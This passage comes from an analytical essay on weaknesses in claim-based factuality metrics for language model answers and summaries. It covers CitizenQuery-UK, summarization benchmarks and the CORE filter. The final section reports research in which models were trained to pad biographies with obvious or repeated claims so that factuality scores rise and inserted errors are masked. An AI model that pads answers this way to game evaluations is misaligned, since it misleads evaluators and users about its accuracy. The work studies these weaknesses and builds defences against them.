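| 10 | 26.6 | 20.6 | 15.4 | 10.6 |
| 14 | 30.6 | 23.7 | 19.4 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 36.6 | 28.3 | 25.4 | 17.5 |

If the average reference answer contains 12 or more facts, Gemini 3 Flash's figures are compatible with one supported claim per fact. Claude 4.5 Haiku's figures would be compatible with that only if the average reference answer contained about 57 facts, which is too many to fit in 80 words.

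This is an illustration based on averages, not a measurement. The true number of supported claims would be smaller if the longest answers had the lowest precision, and a few extremely long answers could have raised the average number of extra claims. Only a very skewed distribution would eliminate the surplus.

### Where the surplus could come from

Restatement is one possible explanation. Majithia and colleagues describe the most verbose answers, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku's, as long texts with tables and "repeated or loosely related information". The verifier would count a repeated fact as supported every time, but the loosely related material should count as unsupported.

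The surplus could also come from fine splitting. An answer may use three sentences to say what the reference says in one, and the splitter may then extract overlapping claims from each. But when people checked the splitter's output, they rarely found claims that overlapped or meant the same thing, even in long lists. If that holds for Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers, neither restatement nor overlapping splits can explain ten surplus claims. This finding is also hard to reconcile with the repetition that the same researchers noticed in those answers. Perhaps the checkers looked mostly at less verbose texts, or didn't compare claims from distant paragraphs.

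The remaining possibility is that the verifier makes errors. The reference answer about the theory test says that learners get a driver number after applying for a provisional licence. A claim that the number is printed on the licence is true and closely related, but the reference doesn't contain it. A lenient verifier might accept this claim, though a strict one would reject it. Majithia and colleagues report only minor differences between human and model verdicts, but they give no agreement rate, and the 100 outputs they sampled came from several stages of the process.

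Other tests of the same model family don't show general leniency. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, had Llama 3.1 verify claims from three models' biographies that people had already checked against Wikipedia. The FActScores from Llama 3.1 were 45.3, 56.7 and 62.5, compared with 42.5, 58.3 and 71.5 from people. Llama 3.1 therefore scored one model's biographies slightly higher than people did and another's much lower. Overall scores like these can hide individual errors that offset each other, and matching a claim to a short list of facts is a different task from checking it against Wikipedia passages.

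*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a splitter leaves a statement with several parts in one piece, the verifier tends to accept the whole statement on evidence for only part of it. For example, the verifier could accept "You pay the £23 fee online" when the reference mentions paying online but gives no amount.

The spread of the scores also suggests a problem with the verifier. GPT-5.2 had a median of 0.956, a mean of 0.810 and a standard deviation of 0.33. A model would get nearly the same figures if 85% of its answers scored 0.95 and the rest scored zero. Majithia and colleagues interpret the long tail of low scores as a sign that models fail unpredictably, but a verifier that tended to accept or reject all the claims in an answer together would produce the same pattern. A careful comparison of a long answer with an 80-word reference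 should give intermediate scores more often.

The published figures are not enough to determine how much each cause contributed. Recording which reference fact supports each claim would help, because researchers could then count the distinct facts an answer covers. They could also merge duplicate claims before scoring.

### Whether the score penalizes redundancy

Majithia and colleagues chose F1@K because a model could "cheat" on plain accuracy by repeating one correct fact. They describe the metric in two ways, neither of which is quite right. They write that it penalizes redundancy and excessive verbosity, then open the next section by saying that it disregards claims beyond $K$. Some possible answers to the theory test question show why both descriptions are inexact, assuming that the reference has 14 facts and the verifier makes no mistakes.

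| Answer | Claims | Supported | Extra claims | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 facts, once each | 14 | 14 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One of the facts in 14 different wordings | 14 | 14 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All 14 facts, twice each | 28 | 28 | 14 | 1.00 |
| All 14 facts and 14 other true ones | 28 | 14 | 14 | 0.67 |

Setting $K$ from a reference answer doesn't help against restatement, because recall still counts supported claims rather than the reference facts they cover. The second answer is nearly useless but gets a perfect score. The verbosity measure does not detect the problem, because the answer has the expected number of claims.

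The score does penalize the last answer. That is appropriate if the 14 additions are filler, but they could include the fee, the pass mark and what to bring on the day. Majithia and colleagues explicitly base the score on the assumption that a model is most useful when it imitates gov.uk in both the amount and the content of what it says. They also acknowledge that people use chatbots partly to gather information from many places.

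The reference answers also contain some padding. One reply about pest control in Wales advises the reader to contact the council, then repeats this two sentences later. An example answer that Majithia and colleagues used to guide the writing of the dataset covers water arrears, though the question was only about council tax. If such remarks become reference facts, an answer that sensibly leaves them out has lower recall.

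### Shorter answers with lower scores

In a second round, the prompts included three example questions with answers in the desired style. Six of the 11 models then made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, went from 8.4 extra claims to 5.0 and from a mean score of 0.842 to 0.797. The other five models made more claims, and four of them scored higher. The score therefore moved in the same direction as the number of claims for nine of the 11 models, although the average score across all models hardly changed (0.813 before and 0.810 after).

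The Open Data Institute, the London research organization where Majithia works, announced that factual accuracy dropped when researchers made models more concise. It suggested that models asked for shorter answers do not prioritize information from gov.uk. That may be so, but F1@K can also fall because an answer has fewer supported claims, even if all of them are correct. Majithia and colleagues report only the combined score, so readers can't tell whether the shorter answers were less accurate or just less complete.

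The announcement also criticizes verbose chatbots for swamping people with unrelated information, and it lists mistakes that could waste people's money or time. For example, an answer from Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. One such mistake in an answer with 30 claims lowers precision by about three percentage points, but a person who acts on it may pay for unnecessary legal proceedings.

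The British government judges each answer from its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, as a whole. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content. Accuracy, as judged by subject experts and automated tools, rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Inaccurate answers often addressed only part of the question. Under this rule, restating the correct parts of an answer doesn't make up for a missing part.

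### How people and models split the same text

Every count so far depends on who or what splits the text. When people split texts from CitizenQuery-UK by hand, they generally found two or three fewer items than the model did. Majithia and colleagues attribute the difference to compound sentences, which models divide into the smallest possible parts.

People also disagree with each other about how to split a text into facts. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) studied German administrative texts from service-bw, a public services portal. They split 13 documents by hand, and two people independently split three of these. Seven models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama and Mistral, received the same guidelines and split 800 documents. To measure agreement, they paired each fact on one list with the most similar unused fact on the other and checked how many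 had a match.

Agreement varied widely between two people, between people and models, and between two models, even after several revisions of the guidelines. The one-to-one pairing explains part of this variation. If one person lists 10 facts and another lists 20, at least 10 have no match, however well the two agree on the content. But the annotators also disagreed about how finely to split sentences. One example sentence, "The dog was brown and very tall", could be one fact, two or three. Three documents are too few to say how much people differ in general.

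The other difficulty was conditions, which are very common in government texts. If a benefit is available to parents under 25 who live in a certain region, a splitter can attach both conditions to every claim or drop them from some. The German study found that models often omitted conditions or generalized too far. Omitting a condition can hide an error. The Open Data Institute reports that Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. If a splitter reduced that to "Pregnant women can get the Sure Start Maternity Grant", a reference answer about England might well support it.

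People sometimes split text more finely than models do. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, the researchers split a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and the legacy of his films into 15 claims by hand, with separate claims for the day, month and year. Their own model-based method, which split more finely than the others they tested, produced eight. The researchers followed Bertrand Russell's idea that a basic fact gives one property of a thing or one relation between things. The people who checked CitizenQuery-UK, by contrast, presumably stopped where a normal reader would.

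The examples in a splitter's prompt matter more than its instructions. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* compared two methods that used the same examples but differently worded instructions, and they produced almost the same number of claims, even though one asked the model to split "as much as possible". Some of the nested claims that FActScore counts, where each repeats the last and adds a detail, also come from the examples, because the examples' writers split sentences that way.

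Reading through sets of claims may not reveal which set works better. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) reports that annotators rated human-written and model-written content units about equally clear, descriptive and free of invented content. Yet the human-written units worked substantially better when researchers used them to score individual summaries of shorter texts.

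### Whether the difference cancels out

Majithia and colleagues argue that a splitter's tendency to find too many claims does no harm because it affects the reference and the tested answer equally and so will "cancel out". Whether the effect cancels out depends on what form the extra claims take. Suppose people would split a reference into 10 facts and an answer into 20 claims, 10 of them supported.

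| Count | Reference facts | Claims | Supported | Extra claims | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.67 |
| By a splitter that finds 3 more in each text, all supported | 13 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 0.72 |
| By a splitter that finds 30% more in each text | 13 | 26 | 13 | 13 | 0.67 |

If the splitter adds the same number of items to both texts, the number of extra claims stays the same but F1@K usually changes. If it adds the same percentage, F1@K stays the same but the number of extra claims grows. The argument can therefore hold for only one of the two measures at a time.

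Finer splitting more plausibly raises the number of claims by a percentage than by a fixed amount, because a longer text has more sentences to split. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* reports how many claims different splitters found in the same biographies. Alpaca 7B's short biographies averaged 11.3 claims with the coarsest method and 22.2 with the finest. GPT-4's long ones averaged 36.2 and 77.7. The finer method roughly doubled the count in both cases, so the gap between the methods grew from 11 claims to 42. GPT-4 wrote 25 more claims than Alpaca by the coarse count and 56 more by the fine count.

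The effect on CitizenQuery-UK is probably smaller. If the splitter produces 14 facts where a person would count 11 or 12, Claude 4.5 Haiku's 16.6 extra claims would become 13 or 14 by a human count, which is still very verbose. Finer splitting also wouldn't explain why so few reference facts supported so many claims if it increased both counts by the same proportion.

Both forms of the argument also depend on the splitter treating the two texts alike. The reference answers are short, plain prose, while Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers contain tables. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FACTEHR*, found that a splitter can behave very differently on different kinds of text. They had four models split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems and counted the facts per sentence.

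| Splitter | Nursing notes | Procedure notes | Progress notes | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2.42 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4o | 2.37 | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.05 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.58 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

In nursing notes, which are short and dense, Llama 3 8B found about two thirds as many facts as o1-mini. In long discharge summaries it found well under half as many, fewer than one per sentence. In progress notes and discharge summaries, the model produced facts for only about a fifth of the sentences, so coarser splitting does not explain the low count. On long notes it sometimes left the list incomplete or got stuck in a loop.

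Llama 3 8B is the direct predecessor of the splitter in CitizenQuery-UK. If the newer model had the same weakness, it would miss more claims in long answers than in short references, and the published figures would understate verbosity. The risk is probably lower in CitizenQuery-UK because Majithia and colleagues reused SAFE's splitting code, which takes one sentence at a time, while the clinical study gave models the whole note.

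Munnangi and colleagues measured each splitter's fact precision, the share of extracted facts that follow from the note, and its fact recall, the share of the note's sentences that follow from the extracted facts. On procedure notes, GPT-4o had 98.5% precision and 78.7% recall, while Llama 3 8B had 84.2% and 49.4%. The better splitters rarely produced unsupported facts but regularly left out content. Medical experts who reviewed 20 of the lists found only one that captured everything in its note. A high count doesn't guarantee full coverage, as some notes still had missing content after a model had extracted more than 200 facts.

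Small models are still commonly used to split text into claims because splitting requires so many model calls. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) split scientific peer reviewers' comments into claims in *Peerify*. GPT-5-mini scored 0.915 on a combined measure of correct and complete extraction, compared with 0.707 for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model that scored lower mainly because it missed claims. They still built their benchmark with Qwen3-4B, citing cost and limits on how fast they could use the larger models.

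### What the splitting method does to the score

To isolate the effect of splitting, *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* used several methods to split the same biographies, which were written by 12 models and came from the original FActScore study. It used the same verifier each time.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% |
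| Prompt with a grammatical analysis of each sentence | 28.1 | 33.8% |
| Original FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Grammar-based program, with a model to tidy its output | 33.2 | 24.1% |
| Prompt with examples in Russell's style | 43.5 | 33.0% |

The coarsest and finest methods gave the same FActScore, although the finest found more than twice as many claims. All the methods that used a prompted model scored within about two percentage points of each other. The grammar-based program was the exception because it produced false or meaningless claims. For example, it extracted "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about John Nash's education and "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights.

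Splitting the text more finely had little effect on precision in this test because it added supported and unsupported claims in similar proportions. It affects recall at $K$ much more. Multiplying GPT-4's average claim count by its FActScore gives about 20 supported claims per biography with the coarsest method and 40 with the finest. With $K$ fixed at 100, F1@K for the same text would be about 0.29 with the coarsest method and 0.45 with the finest.

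*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* judges splitters by the average number of claims that the original sentence supports, and recommends the method that splits most finely. That measure excludes invented claims, but it has the same weakness as recall at $K$, because a splitter that extracted every claim twice would double its score.

Comparisons between models are more robust than the scores themselves, but they can still change with the method. Lage and Ostermann replaced both the splitter and the verifier in FActScore with open models. GPT-4's score fell to 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% in two versions of the original method, but across ten models the new scores had a correlation above 0.99 with those from each version. GPT-4 ranked first of 12 models with the original prompt, but third, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B, with the grammar-based program. About 17% of the claims that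 the program extracted from GPT-4's text did not follow from their source sentences, compared with about 6% for Alpaca 65B.

Majithia and colleagues see an advantage in fine splitting because it gives partial credit to partly correct sentences. Its effect on the accuracy of the verdicts depends on the rest of the method. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the best level of splitting differs between verifiers. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence and the verdicts on those claims were reliable. With general evidence and unreliable verdicts, splitting made no difference or made the results worse. CitizenQuery-UK gives its verifier, a small model, the same full list of reference facts for every claim, so the benefit is uncertain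 there.

A well-made splitter can keep outright mistakes rare. *VetScore* (2026) presents a method for checking long answers to veterinary questions and reports problems in 11 of the 120 text segments examined with their claims. Correcting the faulty splits changed the scores of the affected segments by 0.07 on average, and the average change over all 120 was 0.006. Only three of the 11 problems involved text that the splitter had not divided far enough, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of replacing one acceptable split with a finer one.

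## Summaries and document-based answers: condensing compared with repeating the source

Models often answer from a text they are given, such as a paper to summarize, a transcript, or search results. Many evaluations then measure only whether that text supports the answer. Researchers call this *faithfulness* and usually measure it as factual precision, with the given text as the only evidence. A summary that accurately repeats a false statement from its source therefore counts as faithful, and adding a true statement that the source doesn't contain lowers the score.

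### Why copying is safe

A claim copied from the given text will pass the check unless the verifier makes a mistake or the copy loses an important qualification, because the sentence it came from is its evidence. When the evidence comes from the web, a true claim can also fail because the search missed the right page.

Suppose a trial report says that people who took a new sleeping pill fell asleep four minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A model's summary correctly repeats nine statements from the report, such as the number of participants, their ages and the dose, then concludes that the pill works. A person's summary gives only that conclusion.

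| Summary | Claims | Supported | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine copied statements and the wrong conclusion | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| The wrong conclusion alone | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Nine copied statements, each given twice, and the wrong conclusion | 19 | 18 | 0.95 |
| Nine copied statements and no conclusion | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| The right conclusion alone | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The first two summaries contain the same mistake about the one thing most readers want to know, yet the one with nine copied statements scores 0.9 and the other scores zero. Those statements have some value, because a careful reader might notice the four minutes and distrust the conclusion. But any nine sentences from the report would have produced the same score, even if they only gave the clinic's address and opening hours.

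The last two rows show the opposite failure. A summary that condenses nothing gets the same perfect score as one that condenses the report to its finding, because faithfulness doesn't measure how well a summary selects what to include. A research paper also contains hundreds of statements that a summary could copy, and each copied statement raises any score below 1.

Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, describe software that computes such a score for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a document collection and a model answers from the passages it finds. A judge model splits each answer into statements and checks them using only the retrieved passages as evidence. Rehman and colleagues also asked two people to judge the same 383 statements by the passages and not by general truth. The statements came from answers to 90 questions about an anatomy textbook, a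 policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

Both people found nearly all the statements supported. The judge model agreed with them on 90% to 93% of statements but seldom flagged the same unsupported ones. For the policy brief, its agreement with the people was no better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of −0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the two people reached 0.62 with each other. The judge was GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, and a newer one would probably do better. Still, when most of an answer repeats its source, the score depends on the few statements that don't, which this judge assessed least reliably.

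### Extra statements and reference answers

Evaluators can also compare a retrieval system's answer with a reference answer. In *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025) do this by splitting both texts into statements. A true positive ($TP$) is a statement in the answer that the reference supports, and a false positive ($FP$) is one that it doesn't. A false negative ($FN$) is a reference statement missing from the answer. The correctness score is then one of the following:

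$$\text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{TP}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}(FP+FN)}.$$

Ispas and colleagues give the example of a model asked which country Albert Einstein was born in. "Germany" is enough, but the model may add the size of Germany's population. The extra fact doesn't affect recall, because false positives don't appear in its formula, but it lowers F1 even though it is true. They recommend F1 when an answer should match the form of the reference, and recall when the user wants a particular fact and doesn't mind further details. They used recall in their own tests.

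Neither formula accounts for restatement. Suppose the question is when and where Einstein was born, and the reference has three statements: he was born in 1879, in Ulm, and in Germany. Suppose also that the retrieved passages contain every fact in the answers.

| Answer | TP | FP | FN | Recall | F1 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three facts | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
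| All three facts and three others about Germany | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| The year only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The year only, in four different wordings | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

True positives are statements in the answer, so each rewording counts again, as in CitizenQuery-UK. The last answer leaves out the place of birth but still gets a higher F1 than the complete answer with three extra facts. In practice, a judge model might merge the rewordings.

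Faithfulness is 1.00 in every row. As long as everything in an answer comes from the passages, the score is the same whether the answer is complete or incomplete, short or padded.

### Human summaries with higher factuality scores

The largest recent comparison found that writers who condense the source do better than those who stay close to it, contrary to what the evidence above suggests. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. They used 11,499 sources from five datasets.

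| Dataset | Source | Human summary |
|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Chinese web novels | Editors' synopses |
| SciNews | Research papers | News articles for general readers |
| DiverseSumm | Several news reports on one event | A single combined summary |
| VISTA | Recorded conference talks | The abstracts of the papers presented |
| EurLexSum | European Union laws in 24 languages | Official summaries |

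Liu and colleagues scored every summary with FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStfact, using GPT-5.4 to split and verify the claims in all four. They also changed the evidence so that either the source or the web could support a claim. Each score was a form of factual precision without a target $K$, so a summary got no direct credit for the number of claims it made.

The human summaries scored higher on all four methods, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. Automatic factuality scores therefore don't always favour models, even when copying is safe and the models stay closer to the source.

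The models did stay closer. On all five datasets, the human summaries were shorter in relation to the source and followed its order less strictly. They also used a more varied vocabulary. (The measure of order matches each summary sentence to the source passage that shares most words with it. Paraphrase makes this matching less reliable, so it may account for some of the difference in order.)

Condensing involves selecting what matters and merging statements from different places. Given four annual reports, a person might write that a company has lost money every year since 2020. No single sentence in the source states this, so a verifier has to find four figures and combine them to confirm it. A model that lists the four losses makes four claims that are each easy to check. If the verifier fails to combine the figures, the more useful sentence scores 0 out of 1 and the list scores 4 out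 of 4. The human summaries scored higher despite this disadvantage.

Readers who didn't know which summaries were human also rated the human ones 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness, but found those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent. Liu and colleagues then had 81 people write 120 new summaries without AI tools, following the same instructions as the models. The human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset, so it wasn't a result of the models having seen the published summaries in training.

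People sometimes write longer summaries than models do. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a website about American court cases, publishes summaries that take legal experts one to four hours each. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) compared these with summaries by 12 models for 100 cases. For the shorter cases, GPT-5 sometimes wrote almost 1,000 words where the expert wrote about 700. For the longest cases, with files of 256,000 tokens or more, the experts averaged about 1,200 words, while proprietary models other than GPT-5 typically wrote 500 to 800.

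Dou and colleagues conclude that the models omitted important information more often than they invented it. On a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date and the terms of a settlement, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%. As in CitizenQuery-UK, true details also lowered precision if they were missing from the reference text, here the expert's summary, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of what the model wrote was false.

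### Context from outside the source

People also add information that isn't in the source. A paper on gene editing may never explain what CRISPR is, because its readers know. A journalist covering the paper will probably explain that CRISPR is a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. The explanation is true, and most newspaper readers need it. But a verifier that checks claims only against the paper will mark it unsupported, just as it would a fabricated claim.

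Earlier research treated such additions as errors. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) found that readers preferred summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to human ones, and concluded that most conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary. Part of its evidence was that annotators found 62 hallucinations by people and 5 by GPT-4 in 50 summaries of grouped news stories. But 73% of the human hallucinations were "extrinsic", meaning that the information wasn't in the source, though it could still be true. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) still listed "Out-of-Article Error" as a type of factual error.

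To test how much this convention matters, Liu and colleagues recomputed their four scores using only the source as evidence, without the web. These are the averages over the four methods.

| Dataset | Human summaries | Mean of the five models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
| DiverseSumm | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| VISTA | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
| EurLexSum | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |
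| SciNews | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |

Human writers stayed ahead of the models on four datasets, but all five models outscored them on SciNews, where the human writers had the most reason to explain things. The human score on SciNews was 0.14 below the human average on the other four datasets, while the models' score was only 0.02 below theirs, even though the models' instructions for SciNews also asked for short definitions of technical terms. When Liu and colleagues allowed web evidence again, the human score on SciNews recovered to about the level of the other datasets.

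They take this as confirmation that these claims were legitimate background. It is good evidence, but the web check has a weakness. The human summaries in SciNews are published news articles, so a search for a claim from one can return the article itself or another outlet's copy of it, and the claim then counts as supported because it was published. The models' summaries were newly written, so a search could not return them in the same way. This may explain part of the recovery on SciNews, but it can't explain the human lead on the other four datasets, which was there without the web check.

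As with the biography of Lanny Flaherty, using web evidence also allows filler again, such as the year the university was founded. Neither choice of evidence separates context a reader needs from context nobody asked for, because what counts as necessary depends on the reader.

### Human summaries with lower scores

Another study from June 2026 reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,800 conversations, ranging from short chats to film scripts and committee meetings. The models were told only to summarize the conversation, with no length limit. The researchers then scored the datasets' human-written summaries the same way.

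They measured completeness as the share of reference facts ("key facts") that the summary contains, conciseness as the share of its sentences that contain at least one key fact, and faithfulness as the share of its claims that the conversation supports.

| Summaries | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 39.1% | 65.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, which Zhou and colleagues call the weakest model | 42.6% | 70.1% | 93.4% |
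| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 80.5% | 96.4% |

People scored lower than GPT-5 on every measure, but completeness accounts for most of the gap. They were 43 points behind on completeness and about 15 points behind on each of the other measures.

Length probably explains much of GPT-5's completeness. Restatement can't explain it, because a key fact counts only once, however often a summary repeats it. Gemini 3 Pro listed an average of 15.4 key facts per conversation, and a two-sentence summary is unlikely to include that many. The next table compares the average lengths, in tokens, of the human summaries and the key-fact lists.

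| Type of conversation | Human summary | Key-fact list | Human completeness | GPT-5 completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 333 | 253 | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Screenplay | 415 | 319 | 49.1% | 75.1% |
| Daily life | 38 | 103 | 38.7% | 81.8% |
| Customer service | 56 | 135 | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| Media interview | 47 | 265 | 17.7% | 70.1% |
| Meeting | 113 | 393 | 15.1% | 80.7% |

People did well where they wrote more than the list contains. In healthcare, their summaries were more complete than those of 25 of the 28 models. Where they wrote less than half as much as the list, their completeness never reached 40%. Six types of conversation are too few to establish a firm rule, and the lists are wordier than a summary needs to be because they repeat names in every sentence. But the pattern is hard to explain if people simply failed to notice what mattered.

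The choice of key facts rewards longer summaries. One list, for a radio interview with a reporter flying through Hurricane Gustav, has 11 entries, including the plane's altitude, its model, its number of engines, and a comparison of the storm to a stadium. Someone writing a two-sentence summary would reasonably leave out all four, yet each counts as much as the fact that the reporter is covering a hurricane. Weighting the facts by importance could reduce this problem.

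Gemini 3 Pro reviewed its own list, and human annotators checked only the facts it rejected in that review. By the published counts, about 94% of the 27,631 key facts were included without human review. Lee and colleagues also had models propose the key facts for the 2024 benchmark, but people validated each one.

The conciseness measure sets some limit on length. The matching step assigns each key fact to the single sentence that best supports it, so a closing recap will usually match nothing and lower the score. But a long sentence with one key fact and four trivial details counts as fully concise. The measure can also penalize condensing. "The team discussed the price and design of a remote control" summarizes part of a meeting, but it doesn't match the key fact that the target price is 25 euros because it doesn't state the price. This may be why fewer than half of the sentences in the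 human meeting summaries matched a key fact, even though the lists of key facts averaged almost 20 entries.

Faithfulness is a separate matter, since a short summary can be perfectly faithful. Dilution, as in the sleeping-pill example, may be one reason the human summaries scored lower. The models' summaries averaged about 22 claims. One unsupported claim among 22 gives 95%, while one among five gives 80%, so people and models could make the same number of unsupported claims per summary and still get roughly the scores Zhou and colleagues found. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the long healthcare summaries reached only 84.6%. Another possible cause is context from outside the source. A clinical note may record something the doctor saw but never said aloud, and a check against the transcript would reject it. Some of the unsupported claims are surely plain mistakes, but the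 scores don't show how many.

### Why the two studies disagree

The human writers in the two studies had different instructions. Zhou and colleagues took human summaries from existing datasets, many of them one to three sentences long by convention, and compared them with summaries from models that had no length limit. They describe many of the human summaries as sparse and overly compressed, and warn against treating them as an upper limit for models. Liu and colleagues commissioned new summaries from people who followed the same instructions as the models, which is a fairer test of what people can do.

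The faithfulness figures point to another cause. With only the source as evidence, human summaries averaged 0.80 over the five datasets of Liu and colleagues and 0.82 in the conversation study. Model summaries averaged 0.76 in the first study but between 0.91 and 0.96 in the second, even though the first tested newer models.

The sources may be responsible, since a novel or a law is harder to summarize than a chat, but the verifiers may be too. Liu and colleagues had each of their five models write an abstract of the team's own paper and found eight errors in the five texts. If each abstract contained about 20 claims, about 92% were correct, which is closer to the conversation study's figures than to 0.76. The four factuality methods may therefore have rejected many correct claims. If they rejected as many from people as from models, the human lead is real. Running the conversation study's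 verifier on the summaries from the five datasets would be a direct way to test whether the sources or the verifiers are responsible.

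## Biographies padded on purpose, and a filter against obvious and repeated claims

In the earlier cases, padding was a side effect of how models write and came mixed with material some readers might want. Jiang and colleagues, who described the biography that repeats "Biden is a human", padded biographies on purpose to see how far this could raise a factuality score. They also built a filter called CORE, which removes obvious and repeated claims before the verifier checks the rest.

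A prompt alone can inflate a model's factual precision score. In one example, an ordinary model-written biography of the French footballer Adil Rami scored 81.5%. When the prompt asked for something obviously true about Rami, repeated in different words, the score was 100%.

### Models trained to pad

For the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained models to pad even when the prompt was a normal request for a biography. They wrote five example texts by hand in each of two styles, obvious and repetitive. The obvious texts contain claims that are true of nearly anyone, such as that Rami exists, can move and has some reputation. The repetitive texts take one easy fact and reword it about 20 times. In one, every sentence says that the actor Song Kang graduated from Konkuk University. The repetitive style also allowed a model to list several alternatives when it was unsure of a fact.

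Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023, wrote biographies of about a thousand people in imitation of these examples. Jiang and colleagues then trained both Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on the results. They tested the models on biographies of 112 people held back from training, and repeated the experiment with texts on other subjects. The table shows factual precision for Mistral's normal text and for the two padded styles.

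| Subject and scoring method | Normal | Obvious | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Places, FActScore | 79.9% | 86.7% | 84.9% |
| Places, VeriScore | 78.7% | 67.4% | 78.9% |
| Medical questions, SAFE | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% |

GPT-2's obvious biographies contained almost no information but scored 82.2%, far above the 54.0% for Mistral's normal biographies. GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored only 35.4%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that repetition can raise a model's score only if the model can produce at least one true fact about the person, which obvious statements don't require.

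SAFE's relevance check didn't prevent the increase, probably because a claim like "Adil Rami exists" is relevant to a biography of him. VeriScore did better on the one subject where Jiang and colleagues tried it. Obvious text scored 11 points below normal text, and repetitive text gained nothing. VeriScore's restriction to verifiable claims may have removed most of the safe statements and left the riskier ones.

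Padding raised scores most where normal text was least accurate. The obvious texts scored between 83% and 89% with FActScore and SAFE whatever the subject, so the gain was large where normal text scored 54% and very small where it scored 83.4%.

### Hiding errors among true sentences

A text made only of padding is easy to spot, so Jiang and colleagues also mixed padding into biographies that contained errors. They extracted the supported claims from Mistral's normal biographies, had GPT-3.5 make some of them false, and had GPT-4o merge the claims into a new text. This lowered the average FActScore from 54.0% to 47.7%. They then appended sentences from the models trained to pad to these new texts.

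With all the inserted errors still in place, adding six obvious sentences brought the score to 54.2%, slightly above that of the original biographies, and adding ten brought it to 57.0%. Repetitive sentences raised it almost as much, to 53.8% after six and 56.2% after ten.

The alterations lowered the score less than the description of the method implies. GPT-3.5 was supposed to alter each supported claim with a probability of one half, which should have cut the score to about 27% if the rest of the text stayed the same, but the score fell by only about an eighth of its original value. Many of the changes may have failed or been lost during merging. The test therefore shows that a few sentences of padding can hide a modest number of errors. In texts on culture and entertainment, where the original score was 81.5%, it took 50 obvious sentences to hide a similar proportional drop.

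### How the filter chooses claims

CORE works between the splitter and the verifier, so it can be added to FActScore, SAFE or VeriScore without changing either component. It has four steps.

1. A model checks whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from, since splitters sometimes invent claims.
2. Each claim gets a weight according to how surprising it is.
3. A model checks every pair of claims to see whether one implies the other.
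4. A program chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight, never taking both claims from a pair in which one implies the other.

The verifier then checks only the chosen claims.

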